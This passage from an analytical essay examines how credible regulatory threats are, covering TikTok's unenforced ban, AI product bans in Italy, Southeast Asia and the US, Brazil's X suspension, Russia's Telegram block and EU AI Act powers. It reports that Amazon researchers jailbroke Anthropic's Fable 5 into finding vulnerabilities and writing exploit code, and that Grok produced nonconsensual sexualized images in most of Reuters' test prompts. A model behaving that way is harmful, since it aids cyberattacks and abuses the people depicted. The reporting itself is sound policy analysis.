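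The power plants and the websites together suggest that an AI regulator needs to be able both to see violations and to act on them. Sulfur dioxide stayed under control during the shutdown because instruments kept recording it and a working regulator would eventually read the results. The number of outside companies on websites recovered while nobody was imposing fines, even though anyone with the right software could see them. Some AI rules, such as a duty to label generated images, resemble the sulfur dioxide limits because outsiders can test compliance automatically. Others, such as requirements to secure model weights or test a model thoroughly before release, are more like the particle limits because somebody has to inspect the firm. If an AI agency loses staff or money, compliance with the rules that need inspection would probably slip first, and the public record might show no change.

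## The TikTok ban that the US government chose not to enforce

Coal plants and websites had to guess how much they could get away with, but in January 2025 the US government promised some of the world's largest companies that it would not enforce a law against them. Like a threat, such a promise is worth only as much as the chance that the official who makes it and later officials will keep it, and the companies judged that chance differently.

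### A law that companies obeyed for half a day

In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, to spy on Americans. From January 19, 2025, the law forbade American companies to distribute, host or update the app unless ByteDance sold it. The maximum fine, as set out in an earlier House version, *HR 7521*, is $5,000 for every American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app, or $850 billion for 170 million users.

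The president could postpone the ban once, for 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way. *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that Congress designed the law to depend as little as possible on the executive branch. The law threatened an enormous fine against a few rich companies that could switch the app off.

At first the law worked. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. Joe Biden's administration, which had three days left, said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump's. On January 18, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut off its servers. The app was unavailable for about 12 hours by Rozenshtein's count. No official had fined anyone or threatened to do so that weekend.

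Trump, who would take office the next day, then posted on his social network that he would pause the law and shield companies that supported TikTok. Oracle, Akamai and Amazon's hosting business restored service on January 19. According to Michigan Public's *TikTok is back online in the U.S*, Rozenshtein wrote that the hosts had "lost their minds", since a president-elect can't give anyone legal protection. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores.

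### What it took to persuade Apple and Google

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and to send the companies letters saying they had broken no law. The letters became public in July 2025, after Tony Tan, a software engineer and Google shareholder, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. They appear in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025).

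The acting attorney general, James McHenry, wrote to Apple and Google on January 30 that the Justice Department "will take no action to enforce the Act or impose any penalties". Apple replied on February 8 and Google on February 10, but neither had yet put TikTok back in its app store. On February 11 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told both companies that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims the United States might have had" against them (Bondi, 2025, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*). TikTok was back in both stores on February 13.

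McHenry had promised that the department would not use its claims, but a later attorney general could decide otherwise. Bondi tried to give up the claims so that her successors could not use them. Documents released later indicate that the companies pushed for this. Jacobin's *Big Tech Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple and Microsoft pressed federal prosecutors for more than the first assurances and got it.

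| Company | Resumed service | Assurance at that point | Do the released letters give up the government's claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | January 19 | Trump's post and informal assurances | No |
| Akamai | January 19 | Trump's post and informal assurances | No |
| Amazon | January 19 | Trump's post | Yes in March, but not in April |
| Apple | February 13 | Executive order and two letters | Yes |
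| Google | February 13 | Executive order and two letters | Yes |

The department does not seem to have drafted the letters very carefully. Its April 5 letter to Microsoft left out the waiver, and it sent a corrected one three days later. In a March letter to Digital Realty, which runs data centers, the department gave up the government's claims against Amazon, presumably because somebody copied the paragraph from Amazon's letter.

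### What the gamble was worth

Apple and Google don't report what they earn from individual apps, so the revenue here is an assumption. Suppose an app store has 100 million TikTok users who spend $1 billion a year in the app, and the store keeps 30% of that, or $300 million. The maximum fine is 100 million × $5,000 = $500 billion. This amount equals several years of profit for either company, and the law sets it only as an upper limit, so the last column shows what happens if the government settles for 1% of it.

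| Chance of later enforcement | Expected penalty at the full $500 billion | Expected penalty at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.1% | $500 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| 5% | $25 billion | $250 million |
| 10% | $50 billion | $500 million |

If the company expects the full fine, a year of TikTok revenue is worth the risk only when the chance of enforcement is below 0.06%. If it expects to settle for $5 billion, it can accept a chance of up to 6%.

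The companies' main risk comes from the next administration. Allyn reports in *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025) that the government has five years to pursue a violation. It could act on a violation from February 2025 until February 2030, and on one from January 2026 until January 2031, two years after Trump's term ends. Rozenshtein writes in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that the letters would probably not bind a later administration. He also doubts that the companies could defend themselves by claiming reliance on official advice, because courts reserve that defense for unsophisticated people facing unclear laws.

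Suppose there is a 2% chance that the next administration sues and a 50% chance that the courts then disregard the letters. The combined chance is 1%, so the expected penalty is $5 billion at the full fine or $50 million at the smaller one. With the annual discount factor of 0.8 that Scholz used for a typical corporation, a penalty four years away counts for 41% as much today, which leaves about $2 billion or $20 million. The company would refuse to carry TikTok in the first case and carry it in the second. Its decision depends more on whether the government would actually collect hundreds of billions of dollars than on whether it might sue.

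This also helps explain why the store waited for Bondi's letter. At $300 million a year, the 25 days from January 19 to February 13 cost it about $20 million. The wait was worth that much if the letter lowered the chance of the full fine by 0.004 percentage points, or the chance of a $5 billion fine by 0.4 points.

Once a company had resumed service, it had little reason to stop again. The fine depends on the number of users, not the number of days, so a store that has already served 100 million people adds little to its maximum fine by serving them for another year. Rozenshtein made a similar point in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (2025), where he predicted that the companies would see continuing as no riskier than stopping.

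### Why the hosts moved first

The expected penalty does not explain why the hosts acted sooner than the app stores. The hosts had a weaker assurance that the ban would not be enforced, and a host that served every American user risked a larger fine than a store that served only some of them.

One likely reason is that the app stores had less to lose by waiting than the hosts did. People who already had TikTok could keep using it after January 19, although they could not update it or buy anything in it. If the hosts had held out, the app would have stayed offline for everybody, and the incoming president would have known they were responsible. Oracle had a further interest in keeping TikTok running because, according to an NPR report that month, it was helping to put together a bid for the US business.

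Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests that companies may also have feared angering the administration by turning down its offer and obeying the law. If refusing would have cost the app store $1 billion in lost contracts and goodwill, it would accept up to a 26% chance of a $5 billion fine, compared with 6% without that loss.

Five companies are too few to tell these reasons apart. But all five faced the same law and read the same post on the same day, and two of them treated the promise as something to negotiate over, so an announcement does not have one fixed effect on an industry.

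### Five extensions and a sale

Trump extended the pause in April 2025 and again in June. He granted five extensions in all, although the law allowed only one, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026), and the Justice Department took no public step to investigate anybody. The government asked the app stores and hosts for nothing in return for the pause.

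Rozenshtein wrote in February 2025 that a sale was highly unlikely, since ByteDance had no reason to negotiate with a government that would never carry out its threat. In June he expected the deadline to slip again. It did, but ByteDance also closed the sale he had thought unlikely, on January 22, 2026, a day before the last extension ran out. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45% of the new American company. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% legal threshold for foreign control.

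Extensions could delay a sale without preventing it. Suppose the US business is worth 100 to ByteDance if it keeps all of it and 0 if the ban takes effect, and buyers offer 60 for the whole business. ByteDance sells only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 40%. Now suppose a softer deal lets it keep a minority stake and part of the business, which together with the sale price are worth 85. ByteDance accepts that deal if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 15%. Each extension lowers ByteDance's estimate of that chance, so a government that keeps postponing can still get a sale, but on worse terms.

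According to the Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, a sale must end foreign control and rule out any continuing operational relationship with the former owner. In March 2026, Tan and another engineer asked a federal appeals court in Washington to declare the TikTok deal unlawful. They argue that ByteDance keeps the algorithm, the shopping business and the advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity* (2026). The Justice Department replied in June that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue, Foretek reports in *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge* (2026). In July, government lawyers cleared TikTok for use on official devices, and Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) commented that the old security concerns had "magically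 melted away".

### The best case for the delay

The law was meant to bring about a sale, and a sale took place. In his first order, Trump said the pause would give him time to protect national security while "saving a platform used by 170 million Americans". When he extended it in April 2025, ByteDance confirmed that it was in talks and said any agreement would need approval under Chinese law, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fining Apple could not have made the Chinese government approve a sale sooner.

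A long blackout might also have destroyed what the buyers wanted. TikTok's new owners say that 7.5 million American businesses use it. *TikTok is back in the Apple and Google app stores* (Soo, 2025) reports that the app's short suspension sent thousands of users to RedNote, another Chinese app. This suggests that strict enforcement could have moved part of the security problem to other apps. On this reading, the government behaved like Scholz's flexible agency and accepted a less damaging way to reach the same goal.

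This is a decent argument for giving ByteDance more time, but a weaker one for ignoring the law to do it. Some Democrats in Congress who disliked the ban offered to work with Trump on a law allowing a longer delay, but Executive Functions notes that the administration showed no interest. Such a law would have kept the talks going, left the fine intact for the next deadline, and spared the companies the risk of a lawsuit in 2029.

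### The cost to later threats

Judges usually defer to the government when it says that something endangers national security. Rozenshtein's larger worry is that they may defer less in future if Congress and the president call an app a grave threat and then leave it running because it is popular.

Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a government is sincere about a danger. If a sincere government drops its own measure 10% of the time, and one that exaggerated the danger does so 80% of the time, seeing one measure dropped should lower the observer's confidence to 53%. Confidence would fall less if the observer attributed the decision to a change of president, as firms may attribute a regulator's reversal to a new commissioner.

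So far there is little sign of it in court. In September 2026, a panel of the appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's AI models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The ruling is weak evidence against the prediction, since it is a single split decision about a different agency.

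The companies depended on the president because the letters could be withdrawn, and anything that annoyed the White House might have raised the chance of enforcement. A company would give up as much as $50 million to avoid a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a $5 billion fine. Apple, Google and Microsoft got the claims against them waived, which reduces this risk if the waivers hold. Akamai got no such waiver in the released letters and warned investors that "there is no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability". Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also build or host much of the AI that governments want to regulate, so a president could use the threat of enforcement to get his way on AI as well.

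The arrangement was possible because only the US attorney general can enforce the law. Senator Tom Cotton warned the companies on January 19 that shareholders and state attorneys general might find other grounds to sue, but the hosts resumed service anyway. If the law had also let states collect the fine, a letter from Washington would have given the companies much less protection. If each of 50 state attorneys general had an independent 0.1% chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue is about 5%. A 5% chance of the full fine would give the app store in the example an expected loss of $25 billion.

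## What platforms and AI firms did after bans were lifted

Some governments have used conditional lifting, which means ending a ban in return for promises from the company while threatening to impose it again. The US government, by contrast, asked Apple and Google for nothing when it let TikTok back into their app stores. Conditional lifting gets the company to negotiate and spares the regulator a long fight with the users of a popular product. But a company that can get back in with a promise may see little reason to comply before it is banned.

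### Why a short ban may teach firms to wait

Suppose an AI product earns 100 a year in one country, following a rule costs 12 a year, and a firm that ignores the rule has a 40% chance of being banned in any year. If the regulator lifts the ban once the firm promises to comply, a firm that waits saves 12 and risks only the sales it would lose during the ban. Waiting is cheaper unless those lost sales exceed 30, which would take a ban of about 110 days, whereas a four-week ban would cost the firm less than 8.

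The regulator may be unable to keep a ban in place for 110 days. In the earlier examples, it carried out a threat only if it lost less than 80 by doing so. If it loses 10 from user and ministerial complaints for each week of a ban, it lifts the ban after eight weeks, so any ban it would carry through is too short to make the firm comply in advance.

Even a short ban can make a firm comply if the firm is certain it will happen. In that case, the firm complies if it expects the ban to last more than about six weeks. A shorter ban can be enough if some customers leave for good. If 5% do, the firm loses 5 a year, which is worth 25 today at a discount factor of 0.8. A four-week ban then costs the firm about 33 in total, so complying early is cheaper.

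Once the regulator lifts the ban, the firm has to decide whether to keep its promise. Keeping it costs the firm 12, while a second ban of eight weeks would cost about 15. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if it sees at least about an 80% chance that the regulator will notice a breach and act on it. That chance is far lower if the regulator doesn't check.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Computer Weekly (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, and that without age checks children under 13 could get unsuitable answers. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users and told the authority it was willing to cooperate immediately, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

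The Garante set its conditions on April 11 and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet them (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). The chatbot returned after about four weeks offline. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to give EU citizens a new form for refusing the use of their data in training.

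The Garante kept investigating after it lifted the ban. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that in late 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly, and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. On the first view, this was right because it showed other firms that they could still be punished after a ban ended.

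In March 2025, a court in Rome suspended the decision that fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the decision the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI that any European authority had adopted. The court ruled on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had complied, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU base in one country answers chiefly to that country's authority, and Ireland's had become the lead authority for OpenAI. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* reports that Irish scrutiny of the company continues.

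OpenAI changed its product within a month of the Garante's ban, whereas the fine was overturned after more than a year in court. A company can often delay paying a fine until the court rules, but a ban hurts it in the meantime. Other firms could reasonably conclude that the Garante's bans matter more than its fines.

### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante used the same power again on January 30, 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, which people in Italy and elsewhere had downloaded millions of times within days. It cited the companies' failure to cooperate and a concrete risk to users' privacy, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The order, which had no end date, barred the companies from collecting, processing or storing Italian users' data until they had fixed every problem the investigation raised.

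It is unclear how long Italy's ban on DeepSeek lasted in practice. *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*, published by ECC-Net Italia, the Italian branch of a European network of consumer centers, reports that DeepSeek's service was restored after the company took corrective measures and made data protection commitments. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, does not appear to have announced this. When Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek in 2025, it asked the company how many Italian users it had, which suggests that officials thought it had some.

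The AGCM complained that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. In this case the company cooperated, and after months of negotiation it agreed to launch its first country-specific chatbot, for Italy (The Star, *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*, 2026). It also put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and promised to invest in reducing hallucinations (AGCM, 2026). The AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case in April 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes a 120-day period to comply before fines become possible.

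The AGCM's gentler approach, which resembles that of the flexible agency in Scholz's game, may partly explain why DeepSeek cooperated with it, but the AGCM also asked for much less than the Garante. A line of text below a chat window is easy to add. The Garante was worried about matters such as the transfer of Italians' data to China, which a Chinese company could probably stop only by rebuilding part of its service. DeepSeek also did not follow the example of OpenAI, which had cooperated promptly with the Garante two years earlier.

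### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, is built into his social network X. In January 2026, several governments accused it of helping users make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, according to The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). Grok's safeguards still relied largely on users reporting images after the fact, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

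Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on January 16. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reports that people in those two countries could still reach Grok by changing the settings that tell a device where to find a website, or by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

The Philippines ended its block on Grok after five days, Malaysia within about two weeks and Indonesia after three weeks. X had given Indonesia a written commitment covering stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). An Indonesian official called this commitment "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process", according to Nairametrics'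 *Indonesia lifts ban on Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), and the ministry threatened to block Grok again if it found violations. The Philippine authorities said they had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, but they did not describe the check in the statement quoted in ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

*Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters article in the Irish Examiner, describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok. They gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, and told it that the people in the photos had not consented. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. With so few prompts, a drop of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini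 and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

By then X had announced new curbs, and Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualized images. The private chatbot had improved much less, if at all. Similarly, when inspections stopped, the coal plants kept controlling the gases that instruments recorded but let particle emissions rise.

The second round of tests took place after the Philippines and Malaysia had reopened access, and a few days before Indonesia did. The tests do not prove that X broke its promises in those countries, because X had said it would apply further restrictions where such images are illegal. But any of the three governments could have repeated the test from inside its own country with a few volunteers and a hundred prompts. None of them appears to have reimposed its block. Other AI companies can't tell whether that is because Grok no longer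 produces such images in Southeast Asia or because nobody has tested it thoroughly enough.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The American case is unusual because the government did not accuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of breaking a published rule. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak", and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

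On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

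The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for joint research.

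The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is a better check than any of the Southeast Asian governments described, but the result raises the question of why the ban was necessary. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

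A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, Anthropic consulted the government first and still got a ban, which weakens the incentive for firms to consult. Suppose cooperating costs a firm 12, and firms that don't cooperate face a 30% chance of a ban. If cooperative firms are never banned, cooperating is worthwhile when a ban would cost more than 40. If they still face a 20% chance, it is worthwhile only when a ban would cost more than 120.

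The letter lifting the license requirement on Anthropic lets Lutnick reimpose it if the company breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for deciding whether circumstances have changed and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic could therefore face a second ban even if it keeps its commitments.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that remote access to software is not an export, and that one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order. A company might concede even if it expected to win such a case. If a ban costs it 10 a week and a ruling takes 20 weeks, it loses 200 even if it wins.

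OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, changed its behavior within two weeks. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This looks like the general deterrence seen at the paper mills, where one fine improved compliance across a whole state. But Anthropic's example may not have been enough on its own, because Lutnick had also phoned OpenAI's chief executive to warn him against a public release without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

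Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). They know less about when it would use them. In an August letter, senators asked the administration which standards it uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (US Senate, 2026). Anthropic made the next version of Fable generally available in September and limited the new Mythos to a set of US organizations while it coordinated wider access with the government, according to tbreak. With no published standard, other developers had reason to check with the government before releasing any model.

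### X in Brazil

Two platform bans came closer to the extremes of full enforcement and no enforcement. In Brazil, X had ignored Supreme Court orders to block certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. On August 30, 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the platform until it obeyed every order, paid its fines and named a representative, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X*. He also froze accounts belonging to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover the fines, according to Interaksyon's *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*.

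X, which had more than 21 million active users in Brazil, gave in after about a month. It blocked the accounts, appointed a lawyer as its representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). The court checked each condition separately. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that by the end of September the court was satisfied with everything except proof of payment, and that it kept the platform offline until X corrected a payment sent to the wrong bank account. The ban ended on October 8, after 39 days. Some users had left for competitors such as Bluesky, according to Semafor's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X following disinformation fight* (2024), and such losses can outlast a ban.

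Brazil had an advantage because its conditions had yes-or-no answers. A clerk can find out in a day whether an account is offline or a fine has been paid, but it is harder to establish that a chatbot no longer makes humiliating pictures.

### Telegram in Russia

Russia began blocking the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, after the company refused to hand over encryption keys that would have let the security services read messages. The refusal may well have protected users, so compliance would not have been a good outcome. The case is useful because the block failed so thoroughly. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of internet addresses. This accidentally cut Russians off from Amazon and Google cloud services and from the sites of national news outlets and universities, according to Fortune (2020). Telegram's Russian audience grew from about 15 million to 30 million.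 The head of Roskomnadzor quietly stayed on the app, Riddle reports.

Russia's regulator lifted its block on Telegram on June 18, 2020, after 26 months. Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020) reports that the regulator praised the readiness of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, to fight terrorism and extremism. This was hardly a new concession, since Durov had said in 2018 that he was willing to hand over some data on terrorist suspects. But such promises let the government end a ban that it could not enforce. Freedom House (2020) described the lifting as contingent on Telegram's cooperation, though there was no public check of whether Telegram cooperated.

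Russia later tried to block Telegram again, with better tools. From August 2025 it tightened restrictions on the app and demanded that the company host servers in Russia and build mechanisms against extremism, according to Meduza's *Russia was expected to block Telegram in April* (2026). In early April 2026, only 5% of attempts to use the app without a VPN succeeded, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). Yet Telegram's user numbers had fallen by only about 1.5% in the first quarter, to just over 94 million. The new block was far more effective technically, but it set off what Russia.Post's *The Kremlin Faces Mass Pushback on Campaign to Block Telegram* (2026) calls the country's most serious political crisis in recent years. So a ban can do a government more political harm even as it gets easier to carry out.

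### Did firms learn to comply or to wait?

| Ban | Alleged violation | Enforcement and length | What the firm conceded | Who checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Training on personal data without a legal basis; no age checks | OpenAI shut out Italian users on the regulator's order; about 4 weeks | Clearer privacy information, opt-out forms | The regulator, which later fined OpenAI €15 million | A court annulled the fine over jurisdiction |
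| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy risks; failure to cooperate | Order to stop handling Italians' data; no end date | Warnings about false answers, to a different regulator | No published check of the privacy problems | The second regulator closed its case without a fine |
| Grok, Southeast Asia, 2026 | Sexualized images of people without consent | Leaky blocks; 5 days to 3 weeks | New safeguards; a written commitment to Indonesia | Philippine officials; Reuters in the US and Britain | No reimposed block reported |
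| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | None; a way around the safeguards | License requirement, and a worldwide shutdown by Anthropic; 18 days | New filter, early government access, reporting duties | The Commerce Department's testing center | OpenAI limited a release; the threat remains |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Ignoring court orders; no legal representative | Court-ordered suspension and frozen accounts; 39 days | Obeyed every order and paid its fines | The court, item by item | X returned and some users had left |
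| Telegram, Russia, 2018 | Refusing to hand over encryption keys | Failed block; 26 months | A general readiness to fight terrorism | No published check | The government blocked it again in 2026 |

Bans that cut a company off from customers it valued produced concessions within 39 days. Telegram, whose audience grew during its ban, resisted for more than two years, and DeepSeek made no public concessions to the Garante. Grok fits this pattern less well, because users could get around its blocks and X conceded anyway, perhaps because it feared more countries would block it.

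It is harder to tell whether companies comply earlier the next time. Only X appears in two of the cases. It gave in to Brazil in October 2024, and 15 months later it again failed to satisfy a regulator until after a block, this time in Malaysia. The MCMC imposed the block only eight days after its first notice, so X may have been slow, but nothing in the episode suggests that X had learned from Brazil's ban to act on warnings. DeepSeek did not learn from OpenAI's ban either. The best example of a company complying before a ban is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and in that case a minister spoke with the company by phone.

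This roughly matches the arithmetic at the start of the section. Every AI ban with a known end lasted four weeks or less, which in that example is too short to make a firm comply in advance. Companies seem to have learned how to end a ban quickly, so they can wait until they are banned before complying.

The threat to ban a product again is almost untested. Only Russia has carried out such a threat, more than five years later and along with new demands. Indonesia and the United States have either not had to or chosen not to. In the reputation models, a regulator loses credibility only through violations that firms know about, so Indonesia's threat remains credible until somebody publishes a test from Jakarta showing that the promises about Grok were broken.

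Six cases cannot settle any of this. They range from a court enforcing its own orders to a government demanding the keys to private messages, and two of the companies have the same owner. The sample is also biased towards defiance because it includes only cases that made the news. Suppose regulators warn 100 companies, 90 comply quietly and ten hold out until they are banned. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that companies always hold out. Measuring how often they do would require data on warnings that never led to bans, which regulators seldom publish.

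Regulators can still make waiting less attractive. The Commerce Department reopened access to Mythos 5 in stages, and Brazil's Supreme Court kept X offline over a single misdirected payment. A regulator could combine these methods by letting a product back to some users first, publishing a short list of conditions that outsiders can test, and setting test dates. The firm would still have something to lose after its return, and its competitors could see whether it met the conditions.

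## Whether regulators can escalate against the largest AI firms

Italy's data protection authority began with a ban when it stopped ChatGPT, as did the US Commerce Department when it stopped Anthropic's newest models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, escalate more gradually, in steps that resemble the enforcement pyramid, from a letter asking for documents to the removal of a model from the European market. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2, 2026, so firms don't yet know how far it will escalate.

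### The steps in the AI Act

The steps apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Gao (2026) sets out the main articles in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Several, starting on August 24 |
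| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Tell a firm to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Regulators can impose a fine early in the escalation, so a firm risks one by stalling. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine, and under Article 101 so is refusing access to a model.

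Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, and can make the firm switch off any logs that would reveal what the testers did. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding before it opens formal proceedings, which is its closest equivalent to the order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

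The maximum fine is 3% of a year's turnover, or only about 11 days of sales. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €30 billion, a fifth of it in the EU, and a new model adds €1 billion of profit a month. The largest possible fine is €900 million, so releasing the model a month early would be worth it even if the firm were certain to be fined. If the firm had to withdraw all its models from the EU, it would lose €500 million of sales a month. Those losses would exceed the largest fine after about 55 days and keep growing. For the richest developers, the threat that matters is probably withdrawal under Article 93.

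Using Article 93 would hurt the Commission too. Many European companies run their own products on American models, and the US has threatened to retaliate over the EU's enforcement against American platforms (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). In the pyramid example, the regulator lost 120 by suspending a first offender's product and 50 by suspending the product of a firm that had defied every milder step, and it was willing to lose at most 80. So the Commission may be unable to credibly threaten to withdraw a leading model until the firm behind it has a record of defiance, and the two firms it has questioned most have so far answered its letters.

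### A year of duties without powers

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. MLex reported that in the meantime the Commission relied on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

The EU also offered firms an easier way to show that they complied with the AI Act. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. LawAI, a legal research group, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Commission has indicated it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". OpenAI signed the code. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

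Signing the voluntary code is a little like being in the lightly watched group in Harrington's model, except that a firm gets in by making a promise rather than by passing an inspection. Harrington's scheme works only if firms outside that group are treated worse. If Meta gets the same letters and deadlines as the signatories, firms will learn that the extra trust brings no benefit, and the next voluntary code will probably attract fewer of them.

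Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, calls the Commission's approach during that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the reputation models, this leniency should have done little damage to the Commission's credibility, because the Commission announced a grace period with an end date and kept to it. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began.

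### From the first letters to a possible case

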